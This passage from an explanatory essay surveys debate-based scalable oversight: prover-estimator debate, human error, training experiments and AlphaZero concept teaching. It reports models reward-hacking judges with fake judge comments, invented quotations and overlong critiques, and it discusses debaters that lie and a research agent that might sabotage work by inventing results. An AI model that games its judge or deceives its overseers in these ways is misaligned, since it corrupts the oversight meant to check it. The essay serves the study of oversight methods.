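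Someone also has to write the expansion program. Chen and colleagues, whose protocols work without an opponent, assume that the judge has a description of the computation but is too weak to run it. They leave open the case where the judge has no description, which they say would include training an AI system to do something people don't know how to do. A learned intuition usually belongs to this second case. Its weights describe the calculation completely, but nobody has a description of it as a series of judgements a person might make.

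### The same thesis with a different conclusion

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, use the extended Church-Turing thesis to argue that research on debate has had the wrong focus. If an ordinary or quantum computer can efficiently simulate every physical device, they write, even a superhuman AI system is unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems. This also requires the common assumption that such problems have no efficient algorithm. When a system seems to solve one, as AlphaFold does with protein shapes, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature. An AI system's advantage over people would then come less from computing power than from having learned facts about the world that people haven't.

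This fits Brown-Cohen and Irving's premise but weakens the conclusion that inexpressibility is only a matter of length. Extra steps can make up for a lack of speed but not for missing data. Someone who has never encountered any Swedish can't work out what a Swedish sentence means, even with unlimited paper. An argument that a human could check would have to include a large body of Swedish text as evidence, then explain why it supports a given translation over the alternatives.

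A comment below *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers one of the hardest cases of learned knowledge, translation by a system that was trained on separate texts in each language and has no translated pairs to cite. The commenter suspects that even there a liar would have trouble avoiding contradictions, though nobody in the discussion tested this. The suspicion is plausible because a false meaning for one word has to fit every other sentence in which the word appears, and Bob can ask fresh copies of Alice to translate those sentences too. If it is right, an honest debater could sometimes expose a lie about learned knowledge without justifying that knowledge to the judge.

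### Theorems that treat people as a black box

Brown-Cohen and Irving treat human judgement as a program when they argue that missing concepts are only longer arguments, but in theorems about debate it is modelled as an oracle. A theorem relativises if it stays true when every party can consult the same oracle, whatever answers the oracle gives. Chen and colleagues cite the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute for the view that a result about interactive proofs has to relativise to be relevant to AI safety. This is because developers can question people but don't have the source code of human judgement.

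The theorem IP = PSPACE shows what this demand excludes. By this theorem, a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time checker of any true statement in PSPACE. That seems better than debate, which needs two systems to do the same.

The proof turns logic into algebra. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "*x* and *y*" becomes *xy*, and "*x* or *y*" becomes 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). These formulas give the right results for zeros and ones, and they can also be evaluated at other numbers. If *x* is 3 and *y* is 5, "*x* and *y*" comes to 15 and "*x* or *y*" to −7. The checker tests the prover's claims at randomly chosen numbers. Two different polynomials of degree 100 agree at no more than 100 points, so if the checker picks from a million numbers, it has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing a false polynomial of that degree.

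This method fails if the formula includes a human judgement, such as whether a contract clause is fair. A computer stores the clause as a string of zeros and ones, and a person can read the clause and answer. But the checker needs an answer for a string with a 3 or a 5 in it, and no clause corresponds to such a string. A cleverer proof can't establish the general theorem either, because IP = PSPACE is false once computations may consult a black box, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues note.

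Debate still works because its proof does no algebra on the judge. The judge only has to ask a person an ordinary question at the end. The proof works the same way for any oracle, so it needs no theory of how people reach their judgements.

The claim that missing concepts are only longer arguments fails this test. If the AI oracle's answers were random and unrelated to anything people know, no program that consulted only people could reproduce them. Brown-Cohen and Irving acknowledge that for some pairs of oracles nothing useful can be done with the human one alone, and they exclude such pairs by assuming that an expansion program exists. How closely an AI system's intuition is tied to human judgement is therefore an empirical question, which the extended Church-Turing thesis can't answer.

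It might still be possible to learn more through some access to human judgement beyond asking people questions. Li and colleagues proved that their protocol is about as good as any that only asks questions, so a better one would need such access. They think adapting the algebraic methods is implausible, because it would amount to reading the code of human judgement, but they don't rule out more limited kinds of access.

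Chiesa and colleagues offer one, in which whoever answers a question digitally signs the answer. The AI system can then give a short proof, without an opponent, that it holds genuine signed answers that support its conclusion. However, somebody has to answer and sign every question the argument uses, whereas in debate the systems predict most of those answers and consult people about only a few. Signatures therefore save the checker's time but little human judgement.

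### When people are wrong and nobody knows where

A longer argument also gives people more chances to be wrong. If they misjudge one step in a million, an argument of 10¹² human steps contains about a million misjudged steps. The judge sees only one step, but a dishonest Bob who can predict where people go wrong will steer the debate to one of those steps. Asking several people helps if their mistakes are random, but not if they all make the same mistake, as they might when a step depends on a concept none of them has. For instance, judges who have never learned that a floating object displaces its own weight of water may all give the same wrong answer to a question about icebergs.

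The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate raised the question of whether debate could cope with a human oracle that errs on some limited set of questions. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, sketches a way it could. He assumes people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution, and that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob may replace the human answer with any answer he likes on up to that fraction of questions, but he must first fix a rule that determines which ones. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would survive errors on any set of questions of that size.

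Suppose ε is 1% and the distribution covers only the 300 medical studies that Alice cites, of which 200 support her. Bob can overrule people's judgement of three studies, which is too few to overturn her majority. If her conclusion needed all 300 judgements to be right, Bob could defeat it by overruling just one.

But a realistic distribution covers far more than one debate. If it is spread evenly over a million questions, Bob may overrule 10,000 of them, including all 300 that matter to Alice. Wei Dai raised this problem in a comment, using the example of an oracle that determines whether a program will ever stop. Bob could overrule every answer relevant to one program, because those answers are a tiny fraction of the total. The objection depends on Bob choosing his rule after he sees the question under debate, which the more detailed protocol in Irving's post seems to allow.

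Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε on questions with no known right answers. Irving replied that a larger team of experts with more time can sometimes give more accurate answers to compare against. Failing that, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. He conceded that this sets ε by what is competitive, not by what is safe. His reply didn't address the example of the stopping programs.

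A 1% error rate might also hold only for the questions people normally meet, while trained debaters steer most debates into the 1% that people get wrong. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters end up asking, but they can't infer much about the error rate on those questions from a low error rate on everyday ones. Another commenter pointed out that people's errors also depend on whether they are tired, rushed or being manipulated, and that manipulation can produce errors in a predictable direction. Debaters have a strong incentive to cause such errors.

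Bob's rule for overruling people would usually be too large to write down, so Irving borrows the idea behind cross-examination. The system saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the arguments begin. To find out whether Bob may overrule the answer to a question, the debaters ask Cliff and then reset his memory. The judge can test Cliff on a random sample of questions to check that he doesn't claim too many. But Cliff has to work out a good strategy for the whole debate in advance, which may be very hard. Irving had no firm result for debaters with limited computing power.

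Wrong verdicts may also cause debaters to make more mistakes during training. Lechner and colleagues model debaters who don't know the judge's standards and must learn them from verdicts, without ever seeing the correct answers. If the best cooperating debaters would make *d* mistakes with a reliable judge, then for every *d* above 1 there are problems in which *k* wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to *k* times *d*. With *d* at 20 and 1,000 wrong verdicts, that is roughly 20,000 mistakes. On a problem of similar difficulty, a learner who is told the answers directly would make about 1,000 mistakes plus some multiple of 160.

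In one of their examples, every question has the same right answer. With a reliable judge, cooperating debaters can expect to make fewer than nine mistakes, however many questions they face. If a third of the verdicts are wrong, the errors can be distributed so that no strategy does better than tossing a coin. These are worst cases, and real language models start out knowing a great deal about what people will say. But the results suggest that a judge with a seemingly tolerable error rate could train a system with a much higher one. In the July 2026 version of their paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still list systematic human error as a problem for future protocols to solve.

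## Prover-estimator debate and what it assumes

Doubly-efficient debate and the proposals built on it still require Bob to point to a faulty step or set a test that exposes a bluffing opponent. Prover-estimator debate drops this requirement. Bob only estimates how likely each of Alice's subclaims is to be true, and Alice has to find a mistake in his estimates. If neither of them can find a flaw, Alice, rather than Bob, has now failed to do what the protocol requires.

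Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the protocol in 2025 and corrected its main theorem in July 2026. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a short introduction by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), gives the example of a programmer who puts all the code for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but the reviewer, and even the programmer, may be unable to name one. The reviewer would lose under the older debate rules. In prover-estimator debate, the reviewer can instead assign low probabilities to the programmer's claims, and the programmer then has to show that they are too low.

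### The rules, round by round

The July 2026 version works as follows:

1. Alice makes a claim, and Bob gives the probability that it is true. A random draw with that probability decides whether Alice gets a small starting reward.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too low, too high or about right.
3. She splits the claim into subclaims.
4. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
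5. A random draw from Bob's figures picks one combination, and a rule agreed in advance works out whether the claim would then be true (1) or false (0). If this number is on the side of Bob's earlier probability that Alice named, she gains the distance between the two. If it is on the other side, she loses that distance.
6. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim as the current claim.
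7. When the current claim is a leaf, the judge rules on it, and the ruling replaces the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Step 5 checks whether Bob contradicts himself. On average, Alice gains from this check only if Bob's new figures imply a different probability from the one he gave before and she correctly named the direction of the difference. The stakes rise by a fixed factor each round, so the judge's ruling counts most. At the leaf, a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies the material the judge examines, so Alice can't adjust it to suit the dispute.

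### Why a hidden flaw stops paying

To keep the numbers small, suppose the refund program overpays on exactly one of the 1,000 combinations of ten currencies, ten discounts and ten delivery periods. The shop's accounts don't balance, so both debaters know there is a fault, but neither knows where it is. Alice claims that the program never overpays, and Bob gives that claim a probability of 0.

Alice splits the claim into ten subclaims, one for each currency. Bob answers that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This is consistent with the probability of 0 he gave the main claim, so Alice gains nothing from comparing his answers. It also gives each subclaim a probability of 0.9.

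Now Alice picks the claim about euros. It is probably true, and if so, Bob's figure is 0.1 too low. Suppose the judge could settle the claim at once. If Alice says Bob's figure is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, which averages to zero. If she says it is too high, the gains and losses are swapped, and the average is still zero.

Alice can split the euro claim by discount, but Bob then says there is a 90% chance that all ten new subclaims are true and a 10% chance that exactly one is false. He gives each a probability of 0.99, so his usual error falls to 0.01. After a third split it is 0.001, and the judge tests a single combination. Alice gains 0.001 in 999 debates out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other. Under the old rules, if Bob had chosen which branch to contest by guessing, she would have won 999 of the 1,000.

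Bob never looked for the fault. He only had to describe accurately how little the two of them knew.

This depends on Alice knowing no more than he does. If she could tell that the euro claim was true, she could call his 0.9 too low and collect 0.1 every time. When a commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post raised this case, Irving replied that the protocol assumes two debaters with the same rules of thumb and similar computing power, such as two copies of one model, and that this would not hold if Alice were a much stronger model.

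### Estimates that pass for the truth

In most debates Bob won't have such a simple summary of what he doesn't know, so the general proof uses a looser standard called indistinguishability. Bob's estimates meet it if Alice, on average over many questions, can't tell the true answers from answers drawn at random according to those estimates. In the refund example, a list of ten currencies with one fault placed at random looks to her just like the real list.

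Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such estimates always exist and that Bob can produce them with limited computation. They start with a Bob who treats every combination of answers as equally likely. Then they look for a test Alice could use to tell his estimates from the truth, adjust the estimates to defeat that test, and repeat. They show that the number of adjustments can't exceed some multiple of 2^*q*/δ², where *q* is the number of subclaims and δ is the largest advantage Alice may keep.

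Nobody could carry out this procedure, because each adjustment requires the true answers. It proves that a suitable Bob exists, but training would still have to find him.

### When Bob is the liar

Suppose instead that the program is sound and Bob is lying. He gives Alice's true claim a probability of 0 and repeats his earlier estimates, saying that exactly one currency has a fault and that each is equally likely to have it. These estimates are consistent with his 0, yet each is only 0.1 from the truth. After three splits, he is off by only 0.001. Bob can therefore invent a flaw using the same estimates that protect him when he is honest and a real flaw is hidden.

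The protocol deals with this by raising the stakes tenfold each round. With three splits, the stakes are 1/1,000, 1/100 and 1/10 in the three comparisons and 1 when the judge rules. Alice's starting reward is at most 1/10,000, and Bob denies it to her by giving her true claim a probability of 0. If he lies until the end, he loses 1/1,000 when the judge rules. If he gives truthful figures right after the first split, they differ from his opening 0 by 1, at stakes of 1/1,000, so he loses the same amount. He loses 1/1,000 whenever he stops lying, which is ten times what he saved by denying Alice her reward.

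How steeply the stakes have to rise depends on how thinly Bob can spread a lie across the subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a stability parameter, ρ. Suppose someone changes the answers to the subclaims at random, so that each answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The split is ρ-stable if, however they do this, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

When a conclusion requires all ten subclaims to hold, making one of them false at random changes each with probability 0.1 and always overturns the conclusion, so ρ is 10. For a chain of a hundred subclaims, ρ is 100.

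A majority of studies is much harder to overturn. Suppose 200 out of 300 studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that most of the 300 do. To deny this, Bob has to pretend that at least 50 of the 200 are wrong. Even if he spreads the doubt evenly, he is off by 50/200, or 0.25, on each of them, so ρ is 4. (This kind of redundancy resembles that of a natural latent, which someone can still recover when any one part is missing.)

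The difference grows with each split, if every split is of the same kind:

| | Two-thirds majority | Ten subclaims that must all hold |
|---|---|---|
| Stability parameter | 4 | 10 |
| Liar's smallest possible error after one split | 1/4 | 1/10 |
| After three splits | 1/64 | 1/1,000 |
| Honest prover's guaranteed reward with three splits | 1/256 | 1/10,000 |

The last row is also the reward gap, since a prover who always lies can expect almost no reward. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that the number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows in proportion to ρ^*d*, where *d* is the number of splits. For the chain, ρ^*d* is 1,000, the number of leaves in its tree. A judge who picked leaves at random would find a single false one just as often, so the protocol does no better than random checking on long arguments that need every step.

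### The two guarantees and their price

The corrected theorem gives a bound for each side:

- **Completeness:** If Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim and uses splits that are ρ-stable, her average payoff is at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1). This holds against any Bob, however much computing power he has.
- **Soundness:** For any strategy that Alice settles on, some Bob keeps her average payoff to at most *s*/ρ^(*d*+1) + η, where *s* is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a margin that shrinks as Bob uses more computation.

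Soundness needs neither stability nor subclaims that anyone can answer. The price is that Bob can also defeat a fragile argument that is true.

The soundness proof fixes Alice's strategy first and then constructs a strategy for Bob in response. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits and the other responds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to update Bob several times for every update to Alice. The guarantee is also an average over many questions. A trained Alice should be right on most of them, but the payoff from a single debate doesn't reliably show who was right.

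The margin η has to be very small. With three splits and a ρ of 4, if Alice answers a tenth of the questions wrongly, she gives up only a tenth of 1/256, or about 0.0004. To guarantee that she is right at least 90% of the time, η has to be 1/12,800. The bound on the size of Bob's program is proportional to *q* · 2^(3*q*) · *n* · *d*²/η², where *n* is the length of the question. With ten subclaims per split, this expression comes to about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ times *n*, and the program may query Alice at each step.

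Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's. That is fair by the standards of complexity theory, which treats the number of subclaims as fixed, but the bound doesn't guarantee that a real system could play Bob's part. Bob may need far less effort than the bound allows, as in the refund example, where his best estimates took almost no work.

Each extra subclaim multiplies the bound by a little more than eight. This is a drawback because having many pieces of evidence is often what makes an argument stable. If Alice put all 300 studies into one split, the bound would include a factor of 2⁹⁰⁰, which has 271 digits.

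### The error in the 2025 version

The June 2025 version had a mistake in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed it, and joined the paper as authors. The mistake was in the definition of stability, which limited how wrong Bob could be about each subclaim given the answers to the others. The corrected definition limits how wrong he can be about each subclaim taken alone.

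The difference matters when Bob's errors are correlated. Take the 200 favourable studies again, and suppose Bob's probability for each one is off by at most 20 percentage points. If this limit holds whatever the other answers are, the errors are at worst independent, each with a 20% chance. In that worst case, about 40 studies would be judged wrong on average, and the 50 needed to overturn the majority would be judged wrong less than 5% of the time. But if the limit holds only for each study alone, Bob can claim an 80% chance that 50 studies chosen at random are all wrong and a 20% chance that none are. He is still off by only 20 points on each study, but he overturns the majority 80% of the time.

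The corrected condition is harder to meet because it covers this kind of coordinated lie. Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post reports a proof that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth, using a majority-voting method that goes back to John von Neumann. But that proof used the old definition, so it doesn't establish that these arguments meet the corrected condition. The post also leaves open how often people can find independent evidence, or even recognise it. For example, three reports that a bridge is safe may all depend on one inspection.

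### Could a better protocol manage without stability?

The three researchers who found the error later worked with Brown-Cohen on the October 2026 paper (Li and colleagues). Their new protocol covers the same class of problems and is much simpler. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says whether each is true or false. Bob calculates ρ, which measures how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those answers. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each one could affect the conclusion, and the debate continues there.

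Suppose Alice falsely claims that most of 300 studies support a drug, and lists 200 of them as favourable. At least 50 of those 200 must be wrongly listed, so a random pick from her list has at least a one-in-four chance of being wrong. With three such splits in a row, Bob has at least a 1-in-64 chance of catching her in each debate. Over 191 debates, he has at least a 95% chance of catching her, although the tree has 27 million leaves. If she had listed only 151 studies, a single error could overturn her majority, and Bob would reject the argument as too sensitive.

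With three levels, where each claim splits into ten subclaims that must all hold, Bob would need 2,995 random debates for the same 95% chance. Checking all 1,000 leaves would take less work.

This protocol has stronger guarantees. For each individual question, honesty is the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does. Bob also doesn't need a probability for every combination of answers, so the computation he needs doesn't grow exponentially with the number of subclaims.

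Li and colleagues' limit on what a judge can learn by asking people questions applies to any value of ρ. To be right 95% of the time, the judge needs at least 0.9 × ρ^*d* answers. With three splits, that is 58 answers for the majority and 900 for the chain. A better protocol of this kind would therefore still need stability.

But the protocol makes almost no use of Bob's own knowledge. He needs to understand how the argument fits together, but he doesn't need any idea which subclaims are true. In the chessboard puzzle, an honest debater who knew about colouring could go straight to the false branch, however fragile the argument was. A protocol based only on stability doesn't use this ability. Li and colleagues suggest that a future protocol might exploit Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, though they don't have such a protocol.

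### What the guarantees take for granted

Stability limits how much work it takes to expose a lie. The completeness guarantee also requires provability, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' term for Alice's ability to put what she knows into an argument. Her splits must end in leaves that human judgement can settle, and she must be able to answer the original question, every subclaim she might raise and every leaf.

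The mechanic who recognises a worn wheel bearing by its sound may be unable to meet either requirement, even if she is right nine times out of ten. An honest Bob with the same experience would say 90%. If he said 10% instead, she would have no argument that could get him penalised for it. More computing power or a more favourable ρ wouldn't help her, because both apply only once she has a decomposition.

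So prover-estimator debate is a response to the computational explanation, and it assumes that the conceptual problem has a solution. The theorem's definition of a correct answer rests on the same assumption, since an answer counts as correct if it follows from the human judgements at the bottom of the tree.

Irving explained in the comments on his post why provability is needed. Without it, researchers could satisfy stability with an algebraic trick that re-encodes a problem so that many separate pieces of evidence support its answer. But each piece would be a question about the algebra, and Alice wouldn't know the answer to any of them.

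Buhl and colleagues show what these assumptions mean for a developer. Their 2025 paper sketches a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. The system is an AI agent that does research for an AI company inside a sealed data centre. It might work for twelve hours on a task that would take people one or two weeks, then send out a report. The danger is that it sabotages the research, for instance by inventing results. The sketch rests on four claims:

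1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
2. A system that plays the game well gives correct answers on all but a small fraction of questions.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate from rising.
4. The setting is safe enough to tolerate that many errors.

Buhl and colleagues base the second claim on prover-estimator debate. They compare its results with those of an imaginary procedure that explores every branch of every argument and asks people about every leaf. Debate has to reproduce that procedure's answers to within small disturbances, and those answers have to stay mostly true when disturbed that much. They leave a blank space for evidence of this last condition, called stability.

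They also list reasons why the full procedure could fail even if it were feasible to run. People may be able to know some truths only through rules of thumb learned from many examples. Buhl and colleagues think this objection is especially plausible in AI research, where a good researcher's taste in projects may be hard to defend step by step. Elsewhere they warn that turning such knowledge into deductive arguments could require very large trees, which would slow training. Prover-estimator debate also lacks cross-examination, so a debater could give one word different meanings in different subclaims.

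They don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument along these lines. If stability fails, they expect the protocol to return no answer, which is safe but useless. Nobody has measured what share of important questions would end this way, which determines how serious the problem is.

### Barnes's objection

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but wrote that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She called the paper's title "a bit misleading". The problem she and Christiano had described was how to tell an obfuscated argument from an honest one with the same structure. They had never denied that a judge could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She also wrote that the new protocol doesn't solve the examples in their original report.

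Barnes saw two ways debate might still work. One is that the problem could turn out to be rare, either because it is hard to build an obfuscated argument for an arbitrary claim or because honest debaters usually have a short, stable argument available. She thought it plausible that the honest players in her experiments had used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But she also thought counterexamples were easy to find, such as a system that has learned to translate without any paired texts.

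The other possibility is a protocol that can determine whether the debaters would know which branch contained a flaw if there were one. It could accept some long, fragile arguments, including many mathematical proofs, because experts have concepts that let them quickly judge whether a proposed lemma is right. Barnes noted that even this wouldn't recover everything a model knows, since there may be no human-understandable argument for some of it.

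Irving replied, "I agree with this!" He said his team hoped to run more experiments with people and build datasets for detecting obfuscated arguments, because later experiments on overseeing AI systems had been too weak to reveal the problem. The post had already said that the paper doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments. The paper's July 2026 version keeps the title *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, but its abstract says only that the protocol mitigates the problem.

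Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the safety case sketch, asked why Barnes didn't see the result as a bigger step. His view has some merit. Under the older rules, training could reward a system for learning to obfuscate. The new rules should remove that reward, even where they can't help an honest system win. This makes debate safer but leaves Barnes's question about usefulness open.

Pfau suggested studying this by having debaters argue about whether a textbook proof, which they can see but the judge cannot, uses a particular theorem. A dishonest debater could describe a different valid proof, so the honest one would have to appeal to what makes a proof natural. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence of naturalness would look like.

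### Training the debaters

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report the first attempt to train language models on prover-estimator debate from start to finish. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover and estimator started as identical copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and stronger commercial models judged the leaves.

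Training ran for up to 100 rounds. The estimator learned in every round from the correct labels for subclaims, with a penalty equal to the squared difference between its probability and the correct label. The prover trained with reinforcement learning every fifth round, following the advice to train the estimator more often.

Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed during training. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the largest trained for four days. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level even though it could read the passage.

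Guan and Hou conclude that what the theory rewards is structurally mismatched with what this kind of training can learn, but their evidence supports a narrower conclusion. A prover that learns every fifth round gets only about 20 updates in 100 rounds, and models that can't split a claim sensibly don't meet the theorem's conditions. Guan and Hou list small models, shallow trees and noisy rulings as limitations. They also didn't plant hidden flaws, so the experiment doesn't show whether the protocol discourages obfuscation.

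Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had more success with a simpler game in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They trained a model similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. One copy, Alice, wrote a solution and another, Bob, criticised it. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The models did not split claims into trees or give probabilities for subclaims.

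Without Bob, Alice soon learned to exploit the judge by inserting fake comments from the judge into her solutions. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all her solutions contained them. Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob present, the judge's verdicts stayed in line with the correct answers for much longer, and Alice's accuracy didn't collapse. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7% with Bob, 72.6% without a critic, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded her for matching the known answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the last two.

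Bob exploited the judge too. In early trials without a length limit, he wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, so Kenton and colleagues had to limit him to 50–150 words. When they weakened the judge, he invented quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply made the verdicts more reliable, though she also resorted to capital letters and accusations. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say that limiting the length of Bob's criticisms may also prevent him from explaining a subtle flaw.

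Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026. In that experiment too, debate training made the solutions more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious complaints and the judge's mistakes got worse. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model Wells and colleagues used could solve most of the problems before training and was limited to 768 tokens (short pieces of text) of private reasoning. They suspect that Wells and colleagues set this limit because the problems were otherwise too easy.

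It is also uncertain how much of the benefit comes from training the critic. Kenton and colleagues found in early trials that critics that weren't trained alongside Alice were no better than no critic. They also cite Gould and colleagues, who generated many attempts and kept the best ones as a substitute for training that takes less compute. In that work, adding criticism improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little.

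These experiments give some reason to think that an opponent can protect a weak judge from persuasion. They provide much less evidence about hidden flaws, because a solution to a competition problem is short enough for Bob to read in full, and the researchers didn't ask Alice to build arguments that neither side could check. The researchers also graded only Alice's final answer, so a judge who spotted a bad step still had to work out whether the answer was right.

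A side experiment by Kenton and colleagues comes closer to the conceptual problem. They gave Bob the correct verdicts during training. When they rewarded him only for saying whether Alice's solution was right, he learned to do it accurately. When they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved very slowly. They suggest that the judge was stubborn or its feedback too noisy. Bob may instead have learned to recognise wrong answers in a way he couldn't turn into reasons the judge would accept, and the experiment can't rule this out.

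## Evidence on whether people can learn what machines know

If the conceptual explanation is right, people should find some of a superhuman system's knowledge hard to learn even with good teaching and plenty of time. Chess is a convenient way to test this because programs have been stronger than the best human players for decades, people have studied the game for centuries, and anyone who doubts a move can play on and see what happens.

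In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched the chess program AlphaZero for ideas that people lacked and tried to teach those ideas to four top grandmasters. AlphaZero had learned chess by playing against itself, without learning from human games.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, an earlier study, found that researchers could identify many human chess concepts in the network's internal activity. Schut's team wanted to find the concepts AlphaZero had that people did not.

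They treated a concept as a direction in that activity, which is a long list of numbers the network computes for each position. To find one, they took a position and compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with a line it had considered and rejected. They then looked for the simplest direction *v* that satisfied

*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every move *t*,

where *z*ₜ⁺ is the network's activity *t* moves into the preferred line and *z*ₜ⁻ is its activity at the same point in the rejected one. "Simplest" means that the absolute values of the numbers in *v* have the smallest possible sum, which tends to make most of them zero. Other positions that satisfy the same inequalities can then serve as examples of the concept.

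In one example, White has a queen and rooks aimed at Black's weakened king. Most players would capture with a rook and press the attack. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first rank, planning to regroup on the other side of the board. This plan is slow and seems to relieve the pressure on Black, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. The researchers roughly describe the concept as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

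The grandmasters saw only concepts that passed two filters. The novelty filter kept a concept only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. The teachability filter kept it only if a second AI agent, which didn't already know the concept, got better at similar positions after training on examples.

Each grandmaster solved some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that each worked through 36 to 48 puzzles in all. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often afterwards, by 6 to 42 percentage points. The largest gain was about five more puzzles out of twelve, and the smallest was one more out of sixteen. One of the concepts was not learned.

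The study had only four players and no comparison group, so some of this improvement could have come from practice or from easier puzzles at the end. It is still decent evidence that the strongest human players can learn at least a few ideas from a system that plays better than they do, but it gives little indication of how many they could learn.

The teachability filter is the main reason. In the preprint, it removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. That figure depends on which network was the student, and a different one might have learned more of them, so the removed concepts aren't necessarily unteachable. But the conceptual explanation predicts that people will be unable to learn some of a machine's concepts, and the filter removed the likeliest examples before any grandmaster saw them.

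Because the student was a neural network, the filter may also have kept concepts that suit networks better than people, or discarded some that a person would have understood. The search could only find concepts that correspond to a single direction in the network's activity, so it may miss anything the network represents in a more complicated way, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge.

The grandmasters learned from examples, without any verbal explanation of the concept. The researchers chose players this strong partly to avoid having to invent a language for AlphaZero's ideas. Like the mechanic who can hear a worn bearing, a grandmaster who has learned this way may choose the right move more often and still have no argument that would satisfy a club player.

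This would help in a debate if the grandmaster were the judge. She could rule directly on a leaf such as "White should regroup", whereas an untaught judge would need a long analysis of variations. But her new intuition would come from examples the system selected. This is fairly safe in chess, since AlphaZero's results show that its judgement is good. On a question without an objective measure of success, a dishonest system could use the same method to teach a judge a bad intuition.

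Chess also makes it hard to say which explanation applies to a grandmaster's original mistake. A move is good because of what follows from it, so a player who could search far enough ahead wouldn't need AlphaZero's concept. The researchers conjecture that people form habits about which ideas matter in which positions, while AlphaZero is freer to combine them. Many of the concepts they found combine familiar ideas in ways that break the usual human principles. If the conjecture is right, grandmasters already knew most of the ideas but lacked a sense of when to use them.

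### Coining words for machine concepts

Outside chess, people may need new words before they can discuss what a machine knows. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues for inventing them. People coin words such as "doomscroll" to avoid explaining an idea at length every time. The paper distinguishes between having no short way to refer to a machine concept and not yet understanding it. A new word deals with the first problem immediately, but helps with the second only if somebody can teach its meaning.

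In a debate, a shared word could reduce a long branch of the argument to a single leaf. But if the judge had learned the word badly, their judgment of that leaf would be unreliable, and the debate would no longer include the longer argument that might have exposed the mistake.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added new words to language models' vocabularies. They trained only the numbers that represent each word, using examples of the behaviour it was supposed to stand for. The new words let them control things such as flattery, the length of answers and whether answers were wrong.

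The researchers then asked the model what each word meant. For the word trained on incorrect answers, the model's description began "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To test these descriptions, they put each one into a model's prompt and measured whether it produced the same behaviour as the word.

Some descriptions that passed made no sense to people. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) describes a model that had learned a new word for one-sentence answers and gave "lack" as a synonym. When researchers added "Give me a lack answer" to their questions, the replies became much shorter. Hewitt's team calls such words machine-only synonyms.

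The model associated the word "lack" with brevity, a concept that everyone understands and that the researchers had picked themselves. The association is odd, but it doesn't prove that the model had an alien concept. People also supplied the concepts of flattery and incorrect answers, and the machine learned a word for each. The more important case for the conceptual explanation is the reverse, where the concept comes from the machine and people don't already have it.

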